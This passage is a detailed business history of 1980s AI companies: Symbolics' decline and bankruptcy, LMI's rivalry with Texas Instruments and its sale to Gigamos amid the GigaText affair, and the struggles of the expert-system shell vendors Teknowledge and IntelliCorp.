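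The board then divided the president's duties among four managers, including Kulp, who had evidently returned, with two directors to help them. Symbolics had a new chairman and chief executive by May 24, according to a *Boston Globe* headline listed in Graylin and colleagues' bibliography. The company had therefore spent about four months without a permanent chief executive during its steepest fall in sales.

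### Layoffs

Symbolics laid off 160 people around the end of 1986, 17 per cent of its workforce, which implies a staff of about 940 beforehand. The vice-presidents for engineering and for sales and marketing were among those who left. Tech Monitor blamed the company's difficulties on AI software firms such as Carnegie Group, which were rewriting their tools in C to run on ordinary computers.

In January 1988, Symbolics announced that it would cut about 10 per cent of its roughly 730 employees. It warned that the costs of the layoffs and of unused capacity would substantially increase its loss for the quarter. The article in Horton gives a loss of only $2.7 million for that quarter, which seems too low to include those charges. Jay Wurts, who became chief executive later that year, reduced the staff to 450, according to Phillips.

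The first staff cuts kept pace with the fall in sales. Staff fell from about 940 to about 660 after the January 1988 layoffs, a drop of 30 per cent, while total revenue fell by 29 per cent between fiscal 1986 and fiscal 1988. A failure to lay people off therefore does not fully explain why Symbolics was losing money. The company had been only modestly profitable at its peak, and since then the price of its machines had fallen while much of its rent and other overhead had stayed the same.

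The layoffs also came in rounds. Weinreb remembers that during this period more and more people saw what was happening and that the company was not reacting. He left in 1988 with several colleagues to start a database company.

### Projects for cheaper computers

Symbolics's cuts included products that might have made it less dependent on expensive hardware. One was a project with Intel to turn computers with Intel's 386 processor into cheap machines for running finished Lisp programs. Intel even added an instruction to the 386 to help with garbage collection, according to Graylin and colleagues. Symbolics's board cancelled the project in the mid-1980s as part of a wider effort to save money after the company missed deadlines.

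The investors also made Symbolics delay or cut work on putting its Lisp processor on a single chip, which would have been much cheaper to produce than a processor spread over several circuit boards. When the chip, called Ivory, eventually appeared, Tech Monitor reported that Symbolics had made it partly to compete in markets that Unix workstations dominated. Symbolics promised three times the performance of its existing 3600 processors, but according to Tech Monitor the company did not expect to use Ivory in products until the second half of the following year.

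On March 3, 1988, Texas Instruments introduced the microExplorer, an Apple Macintosh II with a Lisp processor on an added board, for $15,000 to $25,000. According to the article that Horton reprinted, the company's engineers completed it in less than a year. Symbolics was then planning to release a similar board in August.

The same article quotes a Symbolics spokesman, Neil Weste, who described a plan with three levels:

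- People doing the most demanding work would still buy full Lisp machines at about $50,000.
- A middle group would add a Lisp board to a personal computer or workstation.
- Those with modest needs would run Symbolics software on an ordinary processor.

This was a sensible response to the workstation problem, but Symbolics started carrying it out only after six quarters of losses. Tech Monitor reported that the company's new entry-level Lisp machine, the 3630, still cost $39,000.

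Symbolics launched its own Macintosh system, MacIvory, in 1988. Tech Monitor described it as the company's first product based on another company's computer, aimed at developers who wrote programs on a 3600 and wanted to deliver them on a standard machine. A board for Sun workstations followed in 1989. Weinreb says Symbolics "kept betting on the wrong horses", because the Macintosh was not the leading platform and NuBus, its connector for added boards, later disappeared.

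It is unclear whether the board's cuts ruined the company's best chance of recovery. Noftsker thought the investors were cutting essential programmes, and the case study largely accepts this view, but he was one of the people whose spending they were trying to control. Ivory gives some reason to doubt him, since Symbolics finished the chip and it did not restore sales. An earlier Ivory would have faced weaker competition, however, and might have done better. There is no such evidence either way for the Intel project. Lisp on a 386 could have brought in many new users, but it could also have given existing customers another reason not to buy a Symbolics machine.

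The date of the Intel cancellation is uncertain too. Graylin and colleagues place it in the mid-1980s and connect it with slipped deadlines, but elsewhere they describe the investors' cuts as a response to finances that had become "really bad". If the board cancelled the project in the mid-1980s, it gave up a route to cheaper hardware before the slump, when the company could still afford it. If it was responding to bad finances, Symbolics was already losing millions of dollars a quarter, and a project that would take years to bring in money was an obvious one to cut.

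### Why doubts had little effect

Weinreb thinks the company's beliefs about Lisp machines also slowed it down. People at Symbolics "believed our own 'dogma'", he writes, even as it became less true. Co-workers might treat anyone who questioned it as someone who "just didn't get it" and did not belong to the clan. This made it hard to analyse the company's position objectively. Weinreb remembers feeling only scorn for people who tried to write expert systems in C, and says this attitude was part of the corporate culture.

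This is Weinreb's own memory from about twenty years later, but he includes himself in the criticism and has no obvious reason to invent a fault in a company he otherwise defends. Other people's recollections fit with his. A vice-president of sales who quit in March 1988 said the attitude at Symbolics was "The world will find out" how good its systems were. Francis Feeney, one of the company's lawyers, did not think anybody had considered, during the years of fast growth, what would happen once everyone in Symbolics's existing market had a machine.

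The developers' working habits may have helped sustain the beliefs. They used Symbolics machines all day, and Moon said that they had in mind a user who did exploratory programming, much as they did themselves. For that user, a Symbolics machine was better than a Sun. The developers therefore saw daily evidence that their product was superior, but they could learn very little from it about a bank or an engineering firm that already owned other computers. Graylin and colleagues add that the company developed products without consulting its sales and marketing staff, who spent the most time with customers.

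Still, people could say some unwelcome things openly, as Moon did in 1987 when he conceded the lead in hardware. He and his colleagues still believed that better software would make up for it. This belief was probably Weinreb's "dogma". It was harder to test than a claim about processor speed, and the people writing the software had good reason to share it.

Sear did challenge the strategy, with much more power than an ordinary employee, and lost his job after about thirteen months. Within a few years, Symbolics was selling boards for other companies' computers and concentrating on software, which was close to what he had wanted. His case also shows that Weinreb's explanation is incomplete, because the company's own president argued for change and the board, which had the authority to settle the dispute, let it run for a year.

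### The last years and the bankruptcy

Wurts moved the headquarters from Cambridge to Burlington and focused the company on Ivory and Genera. Phillips says Symbolics then began to make profits again. The profits can't have lasted long, since Weinreb, reading the case study's financial charts, notes losses from 1987 to 1989. In 1991, while Withington was still defending the Lisp machine, the board appointed another chief executive, Kenneth Tarpey. Tarpey sold parts of the company and focused the rest on software tools. Symbolics even began to rewrite its Lisp products in C++, an extension of C, which its programmers had once scorned.

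Court papers that Symbolics (1996) filed with US securities regulators date its bankruptcy petition to January 27, 1993, a day earlier than Phillips does. The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it tries to settle with its creditors. Its programmers wrote the emulator for DEC's Alpha chip during this period, so Symbolics' software did not become independent of the company's own hardware until after the bankruptcy.

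Symbolics looked for new capital and negotiated with at least fifteen possible buyers. In August 1995, it sold nearly everything it owned to Princeton Capital Finance Company for about $535,000, which was less than two days' revenue at its peak in fiscal 1986.

Unsecured creditors, who had claimed about $11.7 million, received nothing, nor did shareholders. Some of those creditors were employees, because the law at the time gave priority to only the first $2,000 that a bankrupt company owed each worker. Symbolics had about $777,000 in cash left for priority claims, taxes and the costs of the case, which included roughly $636,000 in lawyers' fees. A judge in Boston dismissed the case on May 7, 1996, over the objections of two individuals and a moving company.

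## Lisp Machines Inc.: an investor that became a competitor

Richard Greenblatt wanted LMI to grow from its own sales so that no outside investor could control it. But by the end of 1985, the company had taken $40 million from outsiders. One of them, the electronics company Texas Instruments (TI), was selling a very similar computer for less.

### Twenty-three machines

Even LMI's founding depended on an outsider. Greenblatt and Noftsker failed to agree on a joint company in February 1979, and months later Greenblatt still had no company. Alex Jacobson, a consultant working with Control Data Corporation, wanted a Lisp machine for a project, so he put together a business plan and a board and found Greenblatt a partner, Stephen Wyle. Phillips dates the founding to 1980, while Willett (2016), in *Google Translate AI reminds me of GigaText, a blast from Saskatchewan's past*, gives 1979. Willett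 may be dating the first agreement and Phillips the start of business.

LMI planned to take orders, some paid in advance, build the machines by hand and spend the profit on the next design. In its first year it sold about a dozen machines at $100,000 each. The roughly $1.2 million in revenue had to cover parts and wages before any could go into development. By the end of 1983 LMI had sold only 23 machines in all, so sales had slowed after the first year.

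Symbolics started from the same MIT design, but investors' money let it begin work on a successor, the 3600, on its first day. LMI also needed a successor but could not pay for one by selling a machine every few months. Phillips judged that funding growth from sales was a poor way to grow fast or develop products effectively.

### Texas Instruments buys in

In May 1983, Frank Spitnogle joined LMI as president and chief operating officer after 16 years at TI. Around the start of September, TI bought 25 per cent of the company. LMI also began taking ordinary venture capital.

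LMI's new machine, the Lambda, was ready for sale that same September, and it tied the company to TI in another way. LMI had built it around the NuMachine, a computer from MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Western Digital had been developing the NuMachine commercially, and TI bought it in 1983. The NuMachine's main attraction was the NuBus, the shared connections between its processors, memory and other parts. Creeger (1983), in *Lisp Machines Come Out Of The Lab*, explained that an older kind of bus was built around one central processor, with any others subsidiary to it, while the NuBus let several processors share control.

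LMI used this to give the Lambda both a Lisp processor and a Motorola processor that could run Unix, so its owner could run ordinary programs as well. A later version, the 2x2, put two Lisp processors in one machine for two users, who shared the cost of the rest of the equipment. But by the end of 1983 TI owned both a quarter of LMI and the technology its main product was built on.

### From shareholder to rival

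Phillips writes that by the end of 1984 TI was tired of LMI's manufacturing problems and decided to build Lisp machines itself. It licensed the design from LMI, which "had little choice but to agree". The blogger pqnelson's notes date the licence to 1983. The notes are a weak source, but the earlier date is plausible because TI released its own machine, the Explorer, in 1984 and would have needed time to develop it. TI may have bought the rights along with its shares in LMI and decided to use them only later.

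Owning a quarter of LMI gave TI little reason to avoid competing with it. Suppose TI sold an Explorer to a customer who would otherwise have bought from LMI, earning LMI a $20,000 profit. TI's share of that lost profit would have been $5,000, so TI would have gained if it earned more than that on the Explorer.

The two products differed little except in price. According to Phillips, neither LMI nor TI did much work on the processor's architecture, and even TI's later single-chip version used Tom Knight's design from MIT. MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science ordered 400 machines from TI at prices that neither LMI nor Symbolics could match. The order was 17 times the number of machines LMI had sold by the end of 1983, and would have been worth $40 million at LMI's original price of $100,000 each.

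TI also had customers and partners that LMI could not easily reach. The Texas Instruments press release *TI, Apollo Propose Artificial Intelligence Alliance* (1986) announced a plan to connect the Explorer to the networks of Apollo, a leading workstation maker. Tech Monitor later reported that TI had used $6 million of Pentagon money to fit 60 per cent of the Explorer's circuitry onto one chip with 553,687 transistors. LMI would have had to raise a sum like that from its investors.

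TI apparently still manufactured equipment for LMI while competing with it. TI's 1987 results included a charge on contract manufacturing after the bankruptcy of "a major customer". Tech Monitor presumed that this was LMI, and it was probably right, since TI had sat on the committee of LMI's creditors that spring. The charge contributed to a loss in TI's AI business that year, but TI was large enough to absorb the loss and kept selling the Explorer until 1991.

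TI contributed to LMI's failure by taking away its best remaining position, as the cheaper alternative to Symbolics. But LMI was already selling very few machines when TI invested, and TI's money helped keep it going. Symbolics was also well ahead by then and took more of LMI's market share in 1985.

### $40 million of investment

LMI had grown to 170 people by 1985 and had not made a profit since 1980. That summer Wyle brought in Ward MacKenzie, a former group vice-president at DEC, as chairman and chief executive. By November MacKenzie had raised another $18.1 million, bringing the total to $40 million. This was nearly half of all the money LMI ever received. Its 1984 sales had been $10 million.

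The comparison is a little unfair, since investors were paying for future sales, not those of 1984. But LMI's sales per employee were also low. Dividing its 1984 sales by its 1985 staff gives about $59,000 per employee, compared with roughly $120,000 at Symbolics in its best year. LMI's true figure was probably higher, because it had fewer staff in 1984.

LMI's sales seem to have grown after that. Phillips's market shares for August 1986 imply annual sales of about $26 million, more than twice the 1984 level. Sales may still have been well above the 1984 level when LMI went bankrupt, which would suggest that low margins and high costs were the immediate problem. But sales could have dropped sharply later in 1986.

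Under the new management, the board moved most of the company from Cambridge and Los Angeles to Andover, Massachusetts, to save on rent. It also put more effort into software, especially PICON, an expert system for controlling industrial processes. In 1985 LMI announced marketing agreements for PICON with Honeywell and Leeds & Northrup, which already sold control equipment to factories. Selling PICON was more promising than competing with TI on hardware, but in the summer of 1986 the PICON group left to found its own company, Gensym.

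Phillips says LMI could do little to stop them because it was already filing for bankruptcy and had moved back to a small office in Cambridge. This does not fit well with the other evidence. Phillips dates the filing to April 1, 1987, some nine months later, and Tech Monitor placed LMI that May in Lowell, a city near Andover. LMI may have been close to insolvency in the summer of 1986, or Phillips may have confused two separate episodes.

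### The auction

LMI kept doing business after it filed for bankruptcy. Its *Release 3.0 Software Upgrade Price List*, dated April 28, 1987, offered software upgrades to customers who committed to pay by May 31 and sent the money by June 26. By then, the company would probably have a new owner.

Three firms had bid for LMI by the deadline in mid-May, according to Tech Monitor:

| Bidder | First bid | Plans for the staff | Terms |
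|---|---:|---|---|
| Gigamos Holdings, Montreal | $2.75 million | Jobs for everyone | 35 pages with many conditions |
| Data General, a computer maker | $1.5 million | Jobs for everyone | Fewer conditions, but still complicated |
| Symbolics | $900,000 | No clear statement | The simplest of the three |

Data General had already hired MacKenzie, after the court agreed to end his contract with LMI. Symbolics was losing money and laying off its own staff, which may explain both its low bid and its silence about LMI's employees. Gigamos's offer covered receivables (money that LMI's customers still owed), inventory, equipment and licences, so it was offering less than the headline price for the technology itself.

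At least one bidder had signed a non-disclosure agreement to see information about LMI's technology. Tech Monitor guessed that the information concerned the K machine, a Lisp computer that LMI had not yet released. Unlike the Lambda, the K machine departed from the MIT design and used simpler, faster instructions, as RISC chips did.

TI had not bid, but it objected to the conditions on the other bids and asked the court to intervene, which might have let TI make its own bid. It had left the creditors' committee about ten days earlier. TI already had a licence for the older design, so it may have wanted the K machine, or just to protect the money LMI owed it.

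The court set a sealed-bid auction for May 22. Tech Monitor reported that Gigamos won with a bid of $3.25 million, again including receivables. That was about eight cents for every dollar investors had put into LMI. By then, the earlier promise of jobs for all staff had been reduced to an offer for most of them.

### Gigamos and GigaText

Gigamos Systems belonged to Guy Montpetit, a Montreal businessman who also had holdings in Logo Computer Systems, an educational software firm, and in a chip-design company. At first, Gigamos carried on much as LMI had. Greenblatt became an officer of the new company. In a draft letter to customers, Gigamos said it had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of LMI and would continue to service Lambdas from Lowell, using LMI's telephone number. It also prepared manuals for printing under its own logo.

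Montpetit's other venture with Lambdas was GigaText, a company that was supposed to translate Saskatchewan's laws into French. The Supreme Court of Canada had ruled in 1988 that the province's English-only laws were invalid. Saskatchewan could either translate them all or repeal the old guarantee of French-language laws. It repealed the guarantee but still chose to translate some important laws.

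The translation method came from Douglas Young, a computer scientist at the University of Manitoba. As Willett describes it, Young's team gave each English word about ten codes representing its meaning in terms of senses and actions. A computer could then match English words to French ones using a French dictionary with the same codes. The team's demonstration program, written in Lisp for Lambda computers, translated a chosen sample of legal text at about 15 milliseconds a word, and about half the output needed no editing. GigaText never turned this into a working service.

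The province invested $4 million in GigaText for a 25 per cent stake, and a company owned equally by Young and Montpetit held the rest. GigaText then bought Lambdas for about $152,000 each, presumably in Canadian dollars. In a debate in the Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan (1989), the deputy premier defended the price by listing what other Canadian buyers had paid, from $142,000 at the National Research Council to $234,000 at a defence laboratory. But he did not say when they had bought their machines, and prices had fallen quickly. By 1988 the cheapest Symbolics machine cost $36,000. Gigamos had paid as much for all of LMI as 20 to 30 Lambdas would have cost at GigaText's price.

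Opposition members accused the government of paying for worthless assets. They quoted press reports of a trial in Montreal, where a court-appointed auditor had testified that Montpetit kept $1.25 million from the computer sale and spent some of it on a personal loan and two luxury boats. The payment had gone to a firm of Montpetit's in Bermuda, and the judge had reportedly said it would take "a lot of imagination" to think the firm had any right to it. These accounts come from politicians quoting the press before the trial had ended, and the deputy premier asked members to wait for the verdict and for a police investigation. If the Lambdas came from Gigamos's stock and the money went to Bermuda, Gigamos may have received little for them.

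In the Montreal case, a Japanese businessman named Tsuru had sued Montpetit over spending unrelated to GigaText, including, Tsuru alleged, $2.9 million on a Cessna jet. Phillips probably means this suit when writing that a Japanese firm's lawsuit over "an unrelated issue" caused Gigamos to fail. Most likely, the lawsuit cut Gigamos off from its owner's money, and perhaps from its own property, and the company could then no longer pay its staff. GigaText made the affair a public scandal and brought in the police, but Gigamos might have failed even without GigaText. The former LMI business had no other backer, and the K machine never reached the market.

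### Who owns the designs?

Nobody seems to know who now owns LMI's designs and code. Collectors of old computers discussed the question on a mailing list, and Seagraves (2017) tried to settle it in *LMI Lambda?*. One collector, Chris Hanson, had concluded that a government seized LMI's assets during the GigaText affair and now probably owned the rights, but he could not say whether it was Canada, Saskatchewan, the United States or Massachusetts.

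Seagraves had heard instead that Gigamos kept the assets until it went into receivership, in which an outside firm takes charge of a company's property on behalf of its creditors. In this account, the receiver was Coopers & Lybrand, an accounting firm that later merged into PwC, and it could not find a buyer. Gigamos gave much of the equipment to former employees and others in place of money it owed them. Seagraves did not know what had happened to the remaining assets.

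Neither collector cited court papers. Seagraves's version has more detail and explains how some of the machines ended up in private hands, but it wrongly puts the merger a couple of years after the receivership. The merger took place in 1998, about nine years after the scandal. Both versions could be partly true if a court froze the assets first and a receiver took over afterwards.

PwC is unlikely to own the rights even if Seagraves is correct, because a receiver normally manages a company's property without owning it. The rights may still belong to a company that no longer operates. LMI never owned everything in its machines, because it built on a design licensed from MIT, and TI held its own licence. Anyone who wants permission to copy the Lambda's software today would have to work out which parts came from LMI and then find the receivership records.

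## Teknowledge and IntelliCorp: tools that customers could not use alone

Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold expert-system shells, so they had no factories to pay for and could copy their products at almost no cost. Both still ran into serious trouble, with their worst years about three years apart. Few customers could turn a shell into a working system without consultants, and consulting revenue grows only as fast as the staff.

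### Why customers needed help

Rules that make sense individually can interact in ways nobody intended, so adding them to a shell was harder than it looked. In the heating example, the program uses rule 4 to tell an owner with low pressure and dry floors to top up the water. Suppose the engineer adds a fifth rule so that the program asks for a new pressure reading after each top-up. If a pipe is leaking under the concrete, the pressure will soon be low again. Rule 2 then applies, so the program records that the circuit has lost water. It then tells the owner to top up the water and asks for another reading, repeating the cycle forever.

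Experienced developers had the same problem. A programmer who helped bring DEC's XCON into regular use described it in a comment on *AI memories*, a post by a former industry analyst on the blog Software Memories. Each time the developers added rules, the program went into a loop, and finding the cause took hours with poor debugging tools. They eventually used a counter to force the rules to run in a fixed order. Expert systems were supposed to choose the best rule to apply next, so this gave up much of their promised advantage.

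Phillips writes that some of the best programmers in American universities had designed the shells for people like themselves. A typical customer had far less experience. A company's computer department also had to connect the shell to its existing databases. If the shell ran in Lisp, that work required Lisp programmers, who were scarce and expensive.

Suppose a vendor sells a shell for $50,000, and each new customer needs half a year of a knowledge engineer's time. With 100 new customers a year, the vendor sells $5 million of software and needs 50 engineers. With 200, it sells another $5 million of software that costs almost nothing extra to produce, but has to find, train and pay 50 more engineers. Without them, many customers will never get a system working and won't buy more copies.

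Engineers were hard to find in such numbers. According to INPUT, IntelliCorp had about 25 for custom work around the start of 1985, which in this example would be enough for only 50 new customers a year. Teknowledge trained people itself, but Denny Brown, who joined the firm in 1982, told the Computer History Museum that its six-month course had 24 students at its peak.

Phillips reports that venture capitalists pressed expert-system firms to sell products, because a product could become much more profitable than consulting. Teknowledge got most of its early money from large corporations instead, but its managers soon wanted a product too. Neither Teknowledge nor IntelliCorp could give up consulting. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter's yearly review from Cutter Information Corp., estimated that consulting still typically added 35 to 40 per cent to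 a vendor's income from tools, making it a little over a quarter of the two combined.

### Teknowledge turns to software

Teknowledge began by selling training and consulting, which were still its only sources of revenue in the fiscal year that ended in June 1984. INPUT estimated that year's revenue at $2.3 million, up 77 per cent from the year before. More than 170 of the Fortune 500 had bought something from the firm, but its estimated revenue for fiscal 1983 and 1984 together was $3.6 million, or about $21,000 per Fortune 500 customer. Most of these customers were probably still learning about expert systems and had not yet committed to building one.

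Near the end of fiscal 1984, management decided to concentrate on software and packaged training. The company brought out two shells that June:

- M.1 ran on an IBM PC and cost $10,000, including five days of training for one engineer. Phillips gives the price as $12,000.
- S.1 ran on larger computers and cost $50,000 to $80,000, including maintenance and two weeks of training for two engineers.

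In November, Teknowledge added M.1a, a smaller version of M.1 for prototypes and demonstrations, at $2,000. It also cut the price of a four-hour video course, released about four months earlier, from $2,000 to $595.

M.1 and S.1 were incompatible. Teknowledge had written S.1 in Lisp and M.1 in Prolog, another AI language. A customer whose project outgrew M.1 had to rewrite the rules for S.1, so the cheap shell was a poor way to lead customers to the expensive one.

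Teknowledge's usual demonstration, the Wine Advisor, used about 40 rules to choose a wine for a meal. Phillips says it failed to impress corporate buyers, and blames salespeople who had come straight from business school and a lack of time. According to Software Memories, an analyst who helped the company raise money suggested building something more serious, but the company replied that it lacked the resources. The analyst later saw this as a warning that the tools were hard to use, since even their makers were not quickly producing a better example. The wine program may also just have been easy to explain in a sales meeting.

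Teknowledge's management expected software to bring in half of fiscal 1985 revenue. In the last six months of 1985, by Phillips's account, software brought in only a quarter and services half. Brown recalled that the company reorganised into three units to see which would make money: products and training, custom applications for large companies, and government research. Custom applications earned the most. That unit's engineers built some of their systems with S.1 and others with different software that Teknowledge was developing in-house.

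Investors still saw the company as a fast-growing software business. In March 1986 they paid 81 times annualized earnings for its shares, a price that made sense only if profits grew quickly. If that growth had to come from consulting, the company would need to hire at the same pace.

### The move from Lisp to C

At the end of 1985, Teknowledge announced that it would stop supporting Lisp and Prolog and work in C instead. Phillips says Teknowledge was the first major expert-systems firm to do so, and that the decision upset much of the AI community.

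Switching from Lisp to C made commercial sense. Companies already employed C programmers, and software in C was easier to connect with the rest of their systems. Advanced Decision Systems made the same switch with a text-search program. Brian McCune of that company told the Computer History Museum that "no client wants to see LISP product deliveries", because clients worried about maintaining them. The C version also ran much faster.

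Phillips thinks firms that left Lisp early did better than those that delayed, and cites Teknowledge as an example of delay. This contradicts the thesis's statement that Teknowledge moved first. A better explanation for its poor results is that switching to C made the software easier for customers to run and maintain, but they still had to draw out a specialist's knowledge and turn it into rules that worked together. Teknowledge was also slow to finish a new product. Two years after the announcement, it was still testing Copernicus, a shell for large companies that it had developed from M.1 and S.1.

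### Cheap shells and expensive ones

Meanwhile, other companies had started selling cheap shells. By 1988, according to Phillips, Paperback Software's VP-Expert cost $99. A copy of M.1 cost $12,000, and a copy of KEE, IntelliCorp's shell, cost about $60,000.

Like-for-like prices were closer than that. KEE cost $60,000 with training and support but $30,000 without, and the price of M.1 included a course. VP-Expert may also have cost more at times, as Cutter Information Corp. gives its price as $249 in early 1990, though shops often sold it for much less. But even $249 was only about 2 per cent of the price of M.1, a difference too large for the training to explain.

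Paperback had sold some 60,000 copies of VP-Expert by early 1990, about half of them in 1989. Many went to schools, which would probably never have paid $12,000 for a shell. But VP-Expert was also the most popular small PC shell among corporations, where it gave managers a cheap way to experiment. Vendors of small PC and Macintosh shells earned about $6.5 million in the United States in 1989, down from $11 million in 1988, even though VP-Expert's sales had doubled.

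Teknowledge thought VP-Expert was too similar to its own product and sued Paperback. The spreadsheet company Lotus was also suing Paperback over a different program, and Paperback eventually shut down. By then Teknowledge had already lost much of its market. S.1 had also lost its advantage, because other vendors had made their shells run on workstations.

Companies still paid high prices for some shells, though. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that in 1989 vendors sold 237 shells for mainframes, the large central computers used by big organisations, for a total of about $22 million. That is roughly $93,000 each, more than the full price of KEE. Mainframe shells ran on computers that companies already owned, and many employees could use the same system at once. Lisp-based shells brought in a similar amount, $22.5 million, but from 970 copies, or about $23,000 each.

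These figures are approximate. The newsletter called its own method "less than scientific", and several vendors had been reluctant to provide numbers. But the gap between $23,000 and $93,000 is large enough to suggest that high prices alone did not drive customers away. They would pay for a shell that worked with their other computer systems. Teknowledge had been losing M.1 customers to cheaper shells, and it had no finished mainframe product to sell to the companies that would pay more.

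### Teknowledge's collapse, 1987 to 1988

Tech Monitor reported on Teknowledge's results as they came out. Its figures show how quickly sales fell:

| Period | Sales per quarter |
|---|---:|
| April to June 1987 | $5.1 million |
| July to September 1987 | about $4.5 million |
| October to December 1987 | $3.8 million |
| January to June 1988 | about $3.0 million |
| July to September 1988 | $1.7 million |

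The two approximate figures come from working backwards from later totals and percentage changes. In fifteen months, quarterly sales fell by two-thirds.

In mid-1987, Teknowledge's position did not look desperate. Tech Monitor reported that the company expected to lose about $2.9 million in the April to June quarter and a similar amount over the whole fiscal year, so it must have roughly broken even over the first three quarters. Sales for the year were about $20.5 million. (Brown remembered "$25 million a year, something like that" for 1984 to 1986, which is too high.) The company blamed the loss on disappointing software sales, higher marketing spending, and a $1.1 million write-off. It expected the market to grow more slowly than before but was going ahead with Copernicus.

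According to Brown, Teknowledge fired Barry Plotkin, who ran the custom-applications group, toward the end of 1987. Plotkin started another company, and Teknowledge had Brown escorted out when it learned he was leaving to join it. Teknowledge then sued the new company. Brown says the firing "really crippled" the custom-applications group. He is not a neutral source, since he worked for Plotkin and left to join him. But the group had been Teknowledge's biggest earner, and software sales were falling.

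Teknowledge lost $6.7 million on sales of $3.8 million in the October to December quarter. Tech Monitor did not give the year, but it must have been 1987, because the loss was more than double the loss expected for all of fiscal 1987. Part of the loss came from the cost of reorganising. Teknowledge cut 60 of its 200 jobs and closed its direct sales operation. From then on it would sell M.1, S.1 and Copernicus only by licensing them to other firms. Competition from cheap shells would force it to sell Copernicus at 35 per cent of the planned price.

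Teknowledge said that it would emphasise consulting, in the form of knowledge engineering services, and later finished applications. It had fired the head of its main consulting business within the previous few months.

Teknowledge still had $34 million in working capital and no debt, enough to cover five more quarters as bad as that one, but it had trouble finding a profitable use for the money. Peter Weber took over as chief executive. He came from the manufacturer FMC, one of Teknowledge's corporate investors. Teknowledge also sold its federal division, which worked for the US government and its contractors, to ISX Systems for $1.5 million. Phillips gives no date for the sale but mentions it between the layoffs and the merger, which suggests 1988.

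Teknowledge lost $9.7 million in fiscal 1988 on sales of $14.4 million, and in September 1988 it put itself up for sale. The buyer was American Cimflex of Pittsburgh, which had started as American Robot and sold robots and control systems to factories. American Cimflex had made a profit of $48,000 in 1987 on sales of $35.4 million. Under the merger agreement, American Cimflex's shareholders received 58 per cent of the combined company and Teknowledge's received 42 per cent.

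According to Brown, American Cimflex wanted to be a public company at a time when selling new shares was difficult, and Teknowledge was already public and had cash it didn't know how to use. He dates the sale to 1989, while Phillips puts the merger around the end of 1988. Tech Monitor reported the agreement together with Teknowledge's results for July to September 1988, so the two firms probably agreed to merge in late 1988 and may have completed the deal early the next year.

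### Teknowledge after the merger

By early 1990, according to Cutter Information Corp., Cimflex-Teknowledge had become a software development shop specialising in expert systems. It had returned to the kind of work Teknowledge did before 1984, and it was still losing money. In 1993, Frederick Hayes-Roth, one of Teknowledge's founders, took over and restored the old name. Phillips says the company was profitable by the end of 1994.

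Teknowledge now mainly did research for DARPA, a few years after selling its federal division. It also did custom work for financial firms. Brown thought that the software company Intuit bought the financial business in the mid-to-late 1990s, and that the rest continued as a government contractor and went bankrupt in December 2013. He had left in 1987, so his knowledge of these years was second-hand. If the bankruptcy date is right, Teknowledge lasted a quarter of a century after the merger, mostly by selling its experts' time.

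### IntelliCorp and KEE

IntelliCorp sold a more ambitious shell, KEE, to fewer customers. A programmer could use it to represent each machine or part as an object with its own properties, apply rules to these objects, and show the results on screen. According to Software Memories, the usual demonstration looked like a dashboard with dials.

KEE was expensive to start using. At first it ran only on Lisp machines, and *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Apple users' magazine Call-A.P.P.L.E., complained about $60,000 programs that needed $90,000 computers. A customer could therefore spend $150,000 on its first working copy of KEE, not counting its own programmers' time.

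IntelliCorp first sold shares to the public in December 1983. Dinger's *IntelliCorp, Inc* gives the price as $6 a share, and INPUT says the company sold 1.6 million shares and kept $8.5 million after costs. In the fiscal year that ended in June 1984, IntelliCorp lost $1.6 million on revenue of $2.1 million. Its staff grew from 17 to 83, and it spent 64 per cent of its revenue on research and development.

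Revenue then rose quickly, to about $9 million in 1985. IntelliCorp tried to train customers to build their own systems through an apprenticeship programme, but Phillips says the skills were harder to teach than the company expected. IntelliCorp's own engineers built most of the successful KEE systems or worked closely with the customers who did. This was good business for a while, because IntelliCorp could charge three times the industry average for training.

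Peter Friedland, a co-founder of IntelliCorp, told the Computer History Museum that it would be "a nonintelligent customer who bought only the package". He said that most of the revenue from KEE came from the software at first, but that services overtook it over the years.

Custom projects also depended on individual customers' plans. Sperry paid IntelliCorp $4 million, along with consulting work, for the right to sell KEE. Sperry then used KEE to build SeatAdvisor, a system meant to help the airline Northwest Orient get the highest possible price for each seat. But Northwest merged with Republic Airlines during the work, decided that SeatAdvisor was a distraction, and stopped the project, even though the technology may have been working well.

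In 1986, IntelliCorp sold 60 per cent of its biology business to the oil company Amoco for $4 million. Friedland remembered that business as "quite profitable", though not explosive. Its prospects worsened a few years later, when the US government decided to take over a service for biologists that it had been paying the business to run. But the sale made IntelliCorp more dependent on KEE just before the market for expensive shells weakened.

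The company also had over $22 million from its 1985 share offering. Feigenbaum, another co-founder, later said this would have been a good time to use the cash to enter a different business. The founders were mostly specialists in expert systems and biology, and he said the idea "just didn't even enter our mind".

### A recovery in 1988 and 1989

By 1987, IntelliCorp had lost money for six quarters in a row and laid off 30 of its 200 workers, although sales that year were still $20 million. Jeffcoate and colleagues at the research firm Ovum (1988) reported that all of the "Gang of Four" (IntelliCorp, Teknowledge, Inference and Carnegie Group) had lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988. The analysts still expected the industry to grow by more than 30 per cent a year well into the 1990s.

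IntelliCorp responded by making KEE cheaper to use. In 1987 it demonstrated RunTime KEE, which let customers develop a system on a Lisp machine and deliver it to users on ordinary PCs with Intel's 386 processor. Tech Monitor (1987) reported that it would be available in the first quarter of 1988. IntelliCorp also adapted KEE for Sun workstations and connected it to mainstream databases. By 1988 it had announced a PC version of the full KEE, but this needed 10 megabytes of memory and 100 megabytes of disk space, which was a lot for a PC at the time.

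Russell Prince-Wright, who ran IntelliCorp's British subsidiary, later told Tech Monitor that sales of expert-system tools began to take off in 1988, after an "AI winter" in 1987. In 1989, IntelliCorp made nearly $1 million on revenue of $22 million.

Much of that revenue probably came from services and foreign customers. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that all vendors together made $22.5 million from Lisp-based shells in the United States in 1989, and IntelliCorp shared that market with several other firms. KEE was still the best-selling Lisp shell, and almost everyone agreed it had the best features of any expert-system tool. But the newsletter expected IntelliCorp to shrink because the company was "still too large for its limited niche".

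### Kappa and the failed sale

IntelliCorp's managers had reached a similar conclusion about KEE. According to Tech Monitor, the company's technical staff would eventually tell any visitor that Lisp was the world's best programming language but had missed its commercial chance. IntelliCorp had watched Inference try to connect its old Lisp shell to a new one in C and thought the results were unsatisfactory, so it decided to write a new product in C from scratch and keep KEE for AI specialists.

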